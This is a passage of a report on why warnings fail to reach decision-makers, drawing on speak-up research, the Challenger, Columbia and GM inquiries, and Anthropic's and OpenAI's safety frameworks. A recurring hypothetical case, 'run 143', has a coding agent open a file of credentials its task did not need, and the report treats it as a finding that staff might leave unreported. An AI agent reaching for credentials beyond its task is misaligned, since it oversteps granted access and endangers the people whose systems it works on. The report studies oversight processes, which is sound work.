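OpenAI's safety framework does more to address the belief that reporting is futile than the fear of retaliation. It promises to track and investigate employees' reports of non-compliance, and to take corrective action when they are substantiated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored it at 25% for speak-up culture because it guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. The score is for the framework itself, which refers staff to a separate policy on raising concerns.

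### Rules that nobody states

The calculation assumes that the employee weighs up her options. Often she may not get that far. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. They began with interviews at a large corporation, used a survey to check whether the same beliefs turned up elsewhere, and then built questionnaires to measure five of them:

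- The boss identifies with the current way of working and will take criticism of it personally.
- One should have solid data or a solution before speaking.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages one's career.

These beliefs helped explain silence that other known factors did not. Only the last is plainly about punishment. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that speaking can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". They trace such beliefs to early experiences with authority, which would explain why people bring them even to workplaces where speaking up is objectively safe.

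If the evaluator had followed the rule about solid data, she would not have reported run 143 through any channel, because she had one odd result, no explanation and nothing to propose. A policy against retaliation would not have changed her mind if she simply thought half-formed worries were not worth a manager's time. A manager would have to contradict the rule directly, for instance by asking for reports of results that the sender can't yet explain and thanking the first few people who send one.

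### When few reports are a bad sign

A low number of reports may reflect staff silence rather than an absence of danger. Edmondson encountered this problem in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of medication errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals. She expected units with better leadership to have fewer errors, but found that they had more.

Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reviewing charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. The rate of preventable and potential drug injuries ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a questionnaire about their unit. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher error rates (rank correlation 0.74).

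Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units hid fewer errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the questionnaires, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. Coaching also correlated at 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but at 0.31 with errors that chart review also found. One would expect this difference if good coaching mainly affected reporting.

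With only eight units, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.74 runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. Edmondson herself stressed that the study could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected.

Even so, such counts can mislead the people who read them. Suppose one team at an AI company sees 40 worrying test runs in a quarter and reports 24, while another sees 60 and reports 6. An executive who compares the two counts will praise the second team, and may teach the first to report less. To interpret the counts, she needs an independent estimate of how many worrying runs there were. If an auditor reads a random sample of the second team's transcripts and finds 20 worrying runs, of which staff had reported 2, the team's reporting rate is about 10%.

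In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can raise a problem or admit an error without being punished. Teams with more of it engaged more often in learning behaviors, such as asking for help and discussing mistakes, and teams that did so performed better. A meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues (2017) of 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 people, also found that psychological safety is associated with more information sharing and learning.

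Teams that are open about errors may make fewer of them as well as report more. Infection Control Today describes a survey of 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals that linked comfort in reporting errors to a stronger commitment to safe practice, and that commitment to fewer errors. A company that becomes more open could therefore see reports rise at first and fall later, and either change would be hard to interpret without an audit.

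### What happens to the messenger

The sociologist Ron Westrum applied a similar idea to whole organisations. *A Typology of Organisational Cultures* (2004) distinguishes three types, partly by how they treat people who bring bad news. In a pathological organisation, people use information to gain personal power, and managers "shoot" the messenger. In a bureaucratic one, people attend to rules and departmental territory, and managers neglect the messenger. In a generative one, people concentrate on the mission, and managers train messengers to come forward. People in pathological organisations are likely to stay silent mostly out of fear, and people in bureaucratic ones mostly because they think speaking up is futile.

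The typology is memorable but hard to test. Westrum illustrated it with cases, and it is easy to call an organisation pathological when its disaster is already known. Forsgren, Humble and Kim later turned the typology into survey statements for technology workers, and reported in *Accelerate* (2018) that those who described a more generative culture also described better software delivery. But the same people answered both sets of questions. The survey also scored culture on a continuous scale, so it is better evidence that organisations can be more or less generative than that they fall into three distinct types.

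A single label for a company can also hide large differences between its teams. The manager of the most open unit that Edmondson studied thought it essential not to punish staff for mistakes. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse recalled feeling "on trial" in front of her manager after she had harmed a patient. If units in just two hospitals can differ this much, an AI company could easily be generative in its research teams and pathological in the group that ships the product.

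### Association and cause

Much of this research correlates employees' answers with one another, which is a serious weakness. An employee who dislikes her boss may call him unapproachable and also remember keeping quiet, even if his manner had nothing to do with her silence. Cause and effect may run the other way too, since a team that raised a problem and saw someone fix it will probably feel safer afterwards. People may also find it easier to tell an interviewer that they were afraid than that they were busy.

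The mum-effect experiments avoid these difficulties because the researchers decided who would have bad news to deliver, but the participants were strangers or students with little at stake. Most of the evidence about causes therefore comes from outside the workplace, and workplace studies mostly show associations. Edmondson's 1996 study is somewhat better than the average survey because investigators counted errors separately from the questionnaire, but she could not assign managers to units at random.

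It is still worth answering people who report a danger, because answering takes little effort and is worthwhile even if the true effect is half of what the correlations suggest. The objection matters more for a company that treats a good staff survey score as proof that its warnings get through.

### Staff at AI companies

Direct evidence from AI companies is thin. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing their shares, or rights to shares, in the company.

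The 82% figure deserves little weight. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so some of the silence may have been about an exaggerated sales claim. It also named professional risk as the reason for silence, so it missed people who stayed quiet because they thought speaking up was useless. Someone who said nothing in the meeting may have written to her lead afterwards. And if the figure is right, it is close to the 85% among Milliken's MBA students, so AI workers may be no quieter than anyone else.

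Internal surveys can be weak evidence about risk. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined a staff survey about model use that Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 risk report. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. A survey about employees' silence has a further problem, because the most frightened employees may not answer it.

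Many AI workers do speak up, at least about the general direction of the industry. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that over 1,200 employees signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Senior executives signed too, so signing hardly meant defying one's boss. Telling a team lead that their launch has a problem is surely harder.

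Others go to journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through the press. These cases show that some staff are willing to talk, but not whether they had raised their concerns with managers first. AIWI is also running an anonymous survey with Coventry University on what stops staff at six leading AI developers from speaking up. The survey includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to filter out impostors.

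Some pressures, most obviously equity, are probably stronger at these companies than in Milliken's sample. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that they could then lose lucrative future payouts. Equity can also discourage people who don't fear dismissal from speaking up, because a delayed launch may cost them and their colleagues money. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research suggesting that groups behave more dishonestly when they share a reward.

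The same paper describes two legal pressures. Employees may worry that talking to outside reviewers would breach their confidentiality agreements. A company may worry that a review will uncover evidence that it knew of a potential harm and did nothing, which could establish negligence in court. That gives it a reason to discourage written warnings, although the Boeing case shows that directors can also get into trouble for having no records. The paper's remedies include anonymous reporting and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements do and do not cover.

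Fast releases make the unspoken rule about solid data much more damaging. Suppose the evaluator needs two weeks to find out why the agent opened the file, and the release is in one week. She will miss the decision if she waits until her case is solid, but speaking now means asking colleagues to delay months of work for something she can't explain.

An employee who sees a risk may also be unsure whether her colleagues would consider it a danger. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, which suggested that most were not concerned about an existential threat. The two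 surveys asked different questions, and researchers may favour a slowdown for reasons other than existential risk.

Differences in background knowledge seem to explain part of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. A product lead who dismisses run 143 may never have come across the idea that a model might seek out credentials. If the company had decided in advance that staff should report any use of credentials that a task did not require, the evaluator could report the run without first persuading her lead that advanced AI is dangerous.

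## What did the Challenger, Columbia and General Motors inquiries find?

In all three cases, people who saw a danger told someone about it. Engineers argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and others asked for pictures of the damaged shuttle Columbia in 2003. Staff at General Motors discussed a faulty ignition switch for years before the company recalled it in 2014. Investigators later established who had told whom and when, sometimes to the minute, so the cases show in unusual detail what information passed through each channel.

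### Challenger and the call on the eve of launch

NASA, the US space agency, approved shuttle launches through four levels of review. Contractors certified their hardware at Level IV, and project managers at NASA's regional centres reviewed it at Level III. The results went to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme at Level II, and then to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, at Level I. Morton Thiokol built the solid rocket boosters, supervised by NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between booster segments, and since 1982 NASA had classed them as parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

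According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (June 1986), Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on launches in 1985 because hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. He then waived it six times in a row. Aldrich and Moore knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. The problem appeared nowhere in the several inches of readiness paperwork for Challenger's last flight. Marshall did not count O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody filed the anomaly reports that would have gone to Aldrich.

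On 27 January 1986, the day before the launch, a Marshall manager asked a Thiokol colleague whether the company had any concerns about the cold forecast. The question reached Thiokol's engineers in Utah, who explained their serious concerns on a conference call at 5:45 that afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay and suggested telling Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought the engineers had only raised questions that needed looking into, and decided not to escalate.

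Thirty-four people took part in a second call, which began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any previous flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that under it NASA might have to wait until April.

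Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for five minutes and were gone for thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through their sketches and photographs again, stopping when they saw that nobody was listening. Thiokol's senior executive in the room told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision among themselves, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

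Half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died. Mulloy later testified that the O-rings were a Level III issue, that Level III had resolved it, and that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said that he would not have launched if he had known.

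Another warning did reach Aldrich that morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad might strike it, and the head of its shuttle division told his staff to make sure NASA understood that it was not safe to launch. In the meeting, however, Rockwell said that it could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's director of shuttle engineering said afterwards that this had not sounded like Rockwell's normal "no-go", and the Rogers Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous. Ice did not cause the accident, but the episode shows that a warning can reach the right person and still fail because of its wording.

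In both discussions, the contractors ended up having to prove that the launch was dangerous, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. Lund testified that he had not noticed the change until days later. The change made doubtful evidence count for much less. One odd run like run 143 may be enough to show that nobody has yet proved a model safe, even though it cannot prove that the model is dangerous.

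### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Managers and engineers also disagreed about how dangerous the shuttle was overall. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. For the main engines alone, Marshall's engineers estimated the risk at 1 in 300, their managers at 1 in 100,000, and engineers at the engines' manufacturer at 1 in 10,000.

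Managers pointed to the shuttle's record of success, but 24 safe flights were weak evidence for their figure over the engineers'. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% (0.99²⁴) if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and 99.98% if it was 1 in 100,000. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after those flights. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

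Officials also treated the damage as reassuring. On one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius, and tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage was three times as deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a crack runs a third of the way through a beam under the expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the design allowed for no cracks. Thiokol's managers relied on the same margin when they reversed the engineers' recommendation.

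### Following the rules into an accident

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996) that the accident came "from mistake, not misconduct", as she later put it in an article on the research. She rejected the popular account that managers knowingly broke rules to keep to a schedule.

Her best-known concept, the normalisation of deviance, describes how people gradually come to accept as normal something that departs from what they originally expected. The O-rings show how this can happen through small, properly documented steps. A ring erodes, although it was not designed to. Engineers study the damage and conclude that the margin is adequate, and their reasoning passes a formal review. When another ring erodes a little more, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted rather than with the original design.

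Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way an organisation's structure keeps people from knowing things, even when nobody is hiding them. At NASA, the division of work among centres, contractors and levels of review had this effect. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, notes that the engineers spoke up but the relevant information never came together in one place. Turner had described this kind of scattered knowledge twenty years earlier. Vaughan adds that the formal reviews helped keep knowledge scattered, although they were meant to bring it together.

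She also found that people had largely followed NASA's rules, and Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her finding that apparent violations complied with them. For example, waiving a constraint was an official procedure.

Others interpreted the evidence differently. The Rogers Commission had concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate a major customer, and that Marshall tended to contain serious problems instead of passing them on. Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objected to treating the launch decision as the routine work of administrators who were just following procedure. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the commission's work in 1986, blamed years of poor technical decisions about the joint more than communication.

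These accounts lead to different remedies. If managers broke the rules, NASA needed to enforce them, but if they followed the rules, stricter enforcement would not have prevented the launch. Vaughan seems to have the better case on why Aldrich was not told, because the commission itself found that no system required all levels of management to consider constraints and waivers. But the rules did not forbid telling him, and Reinartz chose not to even though his deputy had suggested it.

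### Columbia and the missing requirement

After Challenger, NASA moved control of the shuttle programme to its headquarters and created a safety office there, though without the direct authority the commission had recommended. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day but could not see the damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA and contractor staff made three separate requests for military images of the shuttle in orbit. The head of the photo analysts asked a launch manager in person, a contractor's manager phoned the head of systems integration, and Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team of engineers analysing the strike (the Debris Assessment Team), emailed an engineering manager.

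None of these requests started on the official route, which led through the mission's engineering support room to the Mission Management Team. Two of the managers who had received requests contacted the military anyway, one on 21 January and the other the next morning. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, found out and asked several colleagues, but never the Debris Assessment Team, whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. They said no, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of the second call. A NASA liaison officer later wrote to ask the military not to spend resources on future requests until someone had confirmed them through official channels.

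A manager told the Columbia engineers that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When the board later asked them what that meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the images they needed to assess it. They also took the refusal as a final answer to their own request, though it was partly a reply to an earlier one from the photo analysts.

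Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", printed it out and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He said he did not want to jump the chain of command. Detert and Edmondson later documented an unspoken rule against doing so. The next day, someone in mission operations offered to try to get the images for him. Rocha declined because he thought managers would not change their minds without definitive data.

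The team's status was uncertain. NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team" in such cases, with defined duties and a link to programme managers. This group had the right people but was not called a Tiger Team, so those procedures did not apply to it, and nobody in programme management led it or asked about its assumptions.

### A doubt at the bottom of a slide

The engineers had estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which earlier teams had checked only against debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers believed the foam was 640 times that size. Crater predicted damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick. They discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small debris, although nobody knew whether it would do so for a large piece.

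They presented their findings on 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, and so many people came that some stood in the hallway. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later criticised the slides for minimising the main assumptions and uncertainties. It printed information design specialist Edward Tufte's analysis of the slide about the test data. That slide's title was about how conservative the data were, while the fact that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests appeared at the very bottom, in small type.

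An hour later, McCormack summarised the briefing aloud to the Mission Management Team, without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty in all this". Ham asked whether the absence of a burn-through meant that the only consequence would be replacing tiles, and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked a technical question. This was a rapid case of uncertainty absorption. The official minutes, which Ham and a colleague signed, left out the foam strike. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

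Foam had hit shuttles before, and a readiness review two months earlier had accepted foam strikes as a known risk. Ham privately called the reasoning for accepting them "lousy" in an email during the flight. The board saw the same normalisation of deviance as in Challenger, but its finding is not quite independent support for the concept because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

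### General Motors and the nod

General Motors had much more time than NASA. In early 2014 it recalled about 2.6 million cars because the ignition key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and power steering and disabling the airbags. The lawyer Anton Valukas investigated for GM's board, and his report that year traced the defect to a switch that a GM engineer had approved in 2002 even though it turned more easily than the company's own specification allowed.

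GM's engineers knew by 2004 that the cars could stall. They classed this as a customer convenience issue because a driver could still steer and brake, and they did not realise the airbags would stop working too. GM closed an internal inquiry in 2005 without a fix because no proposed solution had an acceptable business case. In 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash connected the switch with airbags that had failed to open. GM had a copy of his report, but its own investigators took years to make the same connection. The engineer who had approved the switch made their work harder in 2006 by approving a stronger version without changing the part number.

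Valukas described how the problem passed through a long series of committees, with no one person responsible for the decision. Mary Barra, the chief executive, told him about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting nods in agreement with a plan but has no intention of carrying it out. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others. Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. GM initially linked 13 deaths to the switch, but its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124.

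Valukas concluded that GM's most senior executives had not known about the defect until shortly before the recall. His law firm had often worked for GM, which is a reason to be a little cautious about a finding that cleared its leaders. His account of the committees is easier to trust because it embarrassed the company.

### Different failures, different remedies

| | Challenger | Columbia | General Motors |
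|---|---|---|---|
| Time available after the first warning | Under 23 hours | 15 days | About a decade |
| Main channel | A formal conference call | Informal requests | Many committees |
| Where the matter stopped | With project managers, who considered it resolved | With managers who could find no formal requirement | Nowhere in particular |
| Label that made it seem less urgent | "Level III issue" | Maintenance between flights | "Customer convenience" |
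| What might have helped | A duty to tell launch officials about any objection | A right for the engineers to order images | One owner with a deadline |

A remedy for one of these failures could easily make another worse. An extra review meeting might have saved Challenger if Aldrich had attended it, but at GM it would have been another meeting where people agreed to act and then did nothing. Insisting on official channels might have helped at Marshall, but it stopped engineers from getting images of Columbia. An AI company learning from these cases first has to find out whether its warnings are being filtered, lack official standing, or have nobody responsible for acting on them.

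The labels were perhaps the most important similarity between the cases. In each one, someone put the problem into a category that required no action from anyone more senior before anyone understood the problem. People then treated the category as a finding. The security team did the same with run 143 when it closed the ticket because the keys were dummies.

### What hindsight adds

Warnings look clearer in hindsight. Thiokol's engineers had seen hot gas get past an O-ring at 53°F, but they had also seen it at 75°F. Mulloy could cite tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although not in a real joint. Boisjoly admitted on the call that he could not quantify his concern. Feynman pointed out at the hearings that five of the joints held even on the morning of the accident.

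The evidence was still better than the discussion that night suggested. The Rogers Commission counted O-ring damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there was about a 1 in 300 chance (35 in 10,626) that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest. Choosing the cutoff after the accident makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was. But Thiokol and NASA already had these figures, and they spent part of the call arguing about just two damaged flights.

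The Columbia case is less clear. On 26 January, after further analysis, Rocha himself wrote to his managers that there was no safety-of-flight issue. The next day, a group of engineers told their manager that they agreed, although most still wanted the pictures. A manager who asked only for their conclusion would have heard nothing alarming. Furniss reported that the board's chairman told Congress nobody knew whether pictures would have saved the crew.

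Like Turner's case studies, inquiries have the weakness of starting from disasters. Suppose managers overrule a worried engineer before 100 of 1,000 launches. Two of those 100 launches end in disaster, as does one of the other 900. Investigators will find that an engineer was overruled before two of the three disasters. But 98 of the 100 overruled warnings came before a safe flight, so most of the managers will have felt vindicated. In this example, disaster is 18 times as likely when managers overrule an engineer, but nobody could calculate that from the inquiries, because they leave out the 997 launches that went well.

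The reports on the shuttles mention some warnings that worked. NASA called off Challenger's launch on 27 January because of high winds. The remark about Rockwell's "normal" no-go implies that NASA had heard and recognised other no-gos. Inquiry reports rarely give such events more than a sentence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned of a related error, in which investigators blame only the last step of a long process. Investigators could easily make this error with Challenger by focusing on the dramatic call on the eve of the launch, although NASA had been accepting damaged O-rings for years by then.

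### How far AI companies are comparable

The shuttle's record is a useful warning for a company that has released ten models without a catastrophe. Even if each release carried a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe, the company would have a 60% chance of a clean record so far. Normalisation of deviance can also happen at an AI company. If the next coding agent opens a file of keys in 3 runs out of 200, a reviewer may compare that with the single run the company accepted last time and decide that it is roughly in line. Reviewers would then compare the agent after that with 3 runs instead of one.

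This drift may be harder to notice at an AI company. NASA's design allowed no O-ring erosion, so anyone who looked at the drawings could see how far practice had moved. AI developers train a model's behaviour instead of specifying it part by part, and often nobody has written down whether an agent may open a file it does not need. Unless a company sets limits before it tests, it has no original standard to return to.

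AI companies can, however, collect evidence much more easily. Thiokol had data from 24 flights and a handful of cold tests, and Boisjoly had been trying to get better data for months. The evaluator can repeat her task 2,000 times, so a lack of data is a much weaker reason for ignoring her. A company can also restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, whereas NASA could not call back a shuttle after lift-off.

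A shuttle launch was a single decision that named officials had to make by a scheduled time. An AI company may use a model internally for months, release it in stages and keep updating it, so there may be no last point before launch at which to object. GM is probably the closer parallel in this respect, because its cars were on the road throughout and it could have made a decision in any week.

The inquiries may be the hardest part to reproduce for AI companies. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had 13 members and more than 120 staff, who examined over 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 formal interviews. When an AI company's model causes an incident, as in OpenAI's 2026 Hugging Face breach, the company holds most of the logs, and outsiders may learn little about who knew what beyond what it decides to publish.

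## Which meetings, reports and reviews carry risk information in AI companies?

Most frontier AI companies publish a safety framework, which describes how the company tests its models for severe dangers and who decides what to do about the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features these documents share, although the details differ between companies. A framework shows the official route for a finding like run 143. Companies often rewrite these documents, so the dates matter. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

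### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, the main document is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's own specialists assess the dangers and write the draft. Other staff check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead.

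The two executives normally tell the board after they have decided, sending it their decision, the report and the staff's comments. They send the same papers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors. The board and the trust must approve a report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose.

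Sending the comments along with the report is a good precaution against uncertainty absorption. A director can then see that an evaluator objected, even if the final text rates the risk as low. This fails if the evaluator never commented because her team lead had already settled the matter.

Anthropic also promises to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted one with all staff who have regular clearance. If the report claimed that the coding agent does not seek out credentials, the evaluator could read that and know it was doubtful. Few of the channels described so far let the person who saw the problem check how her superiors interpreted it.

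The schedule is a weakness because it can delay findings. A report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can come six months later, so a finding made just after the first date could take about seven months to appear in a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis sooner when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Those 30 days start at the determination, so a slow discussion about what run 143 means would not breach any deadline.

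Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review that takes place before internal deployment, when staff use a model before the public does. It also contains a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. A model may well catch errors that human readers miss, but its review is hardly independent when the assessment is about the model itself.

Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do in response to a finding. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 separated what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasoned that pausing while less careful companies went ahead could make the world less safe.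 It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other cases, more now depends on the two executives' judgement, so it is more important that they hear about doubts as well as results.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper research. A Safeguards Report describes the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The group recommends whether to deploy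 the model, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Run 143 does not fit this process well, because the agent passed its test and opening a file does not show a dangerous level of skill in any of the three areas. The Capabilities Report can include "noteworthy observations" that should affect how readers interpret the results, but whoever compiles it has to decide that one odd run is noteworthy. If the automated test results stay below their thresholds, the group may recommend no further action.

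The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. The framework also lets the committee review decisions and require reports from the leadership, but it cannot ask for a report on something it has never heard of, such as run 143. OpenAI's employees also have to request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, whereas Anthropic circulates its reports without a request.

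The two routes look like this on paper:

| | Anthropic (policy of 8 July 2026) | OpenAI (framework of April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes up the findings | Internal specialists | Staff who compile the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports |
| Who reviews them | Other staff, usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership |
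| What the board gets | The decision, the report and internal comments, normally after approval | Oversight of major releases, and reports it requires |
| What other staff can read | The full report for at least 200, a minimally redacted one for most others | A summary on request |

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI promises to record why it accepts a risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the reasons would no longer hold. This record is useful because the evaluator could read a sentence such as "this assumes that the agent opens only the files it needs" and see exactly which claim run 143 contradicts, even if everyone who took part in the meeting had left the company.

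The same document describes a separate path for incidents. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then judge whether the event counts as a safety incident, rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams. An observation that staff don't count as a safety incident would have to return to the risk assessment process by some other route.

### A finding that reached the top in days

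OpenAI's formal process can work quickly. In early August 2026, its staff were testing Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, describes results from "the past few days" and says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest cybersecurity threshold. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including training.

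It probably helped that the finding fell into a category OpenAI had defined in advance and that the company did not wait for proof. Its May document had already described treating a model as over a threshold when OpenAI could not rule this out. On the eve of the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers ended up having to prove that the shuttle would fail. Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still called the evidence preliminary, so a stricter standard of proof might have let all the work on Astra continue in the meantime.

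The written rules had fallen behind, however. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra had come close to that level.

### Who owns the assessment

While OpenAI was handling Astra, people outside the company were arguing about whether it still had a team for this work. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report on 17 August and added OpenAI's denial a day later. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that the leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement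 reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides accepted that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

This arrangement is reasonable. As The Next Web points out, a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and specialists who sit with the engineers may learn of a problem earlier. But splitting the work by subject makes it harder to spot a problem that doesn't fit any of the subjects. An agent that opens a file of keys might interest the cybersecurity lead, the people who study model behaviour, or nobody. If each lead reports only on her own area, Jain has to notice the problems that none of them covers.

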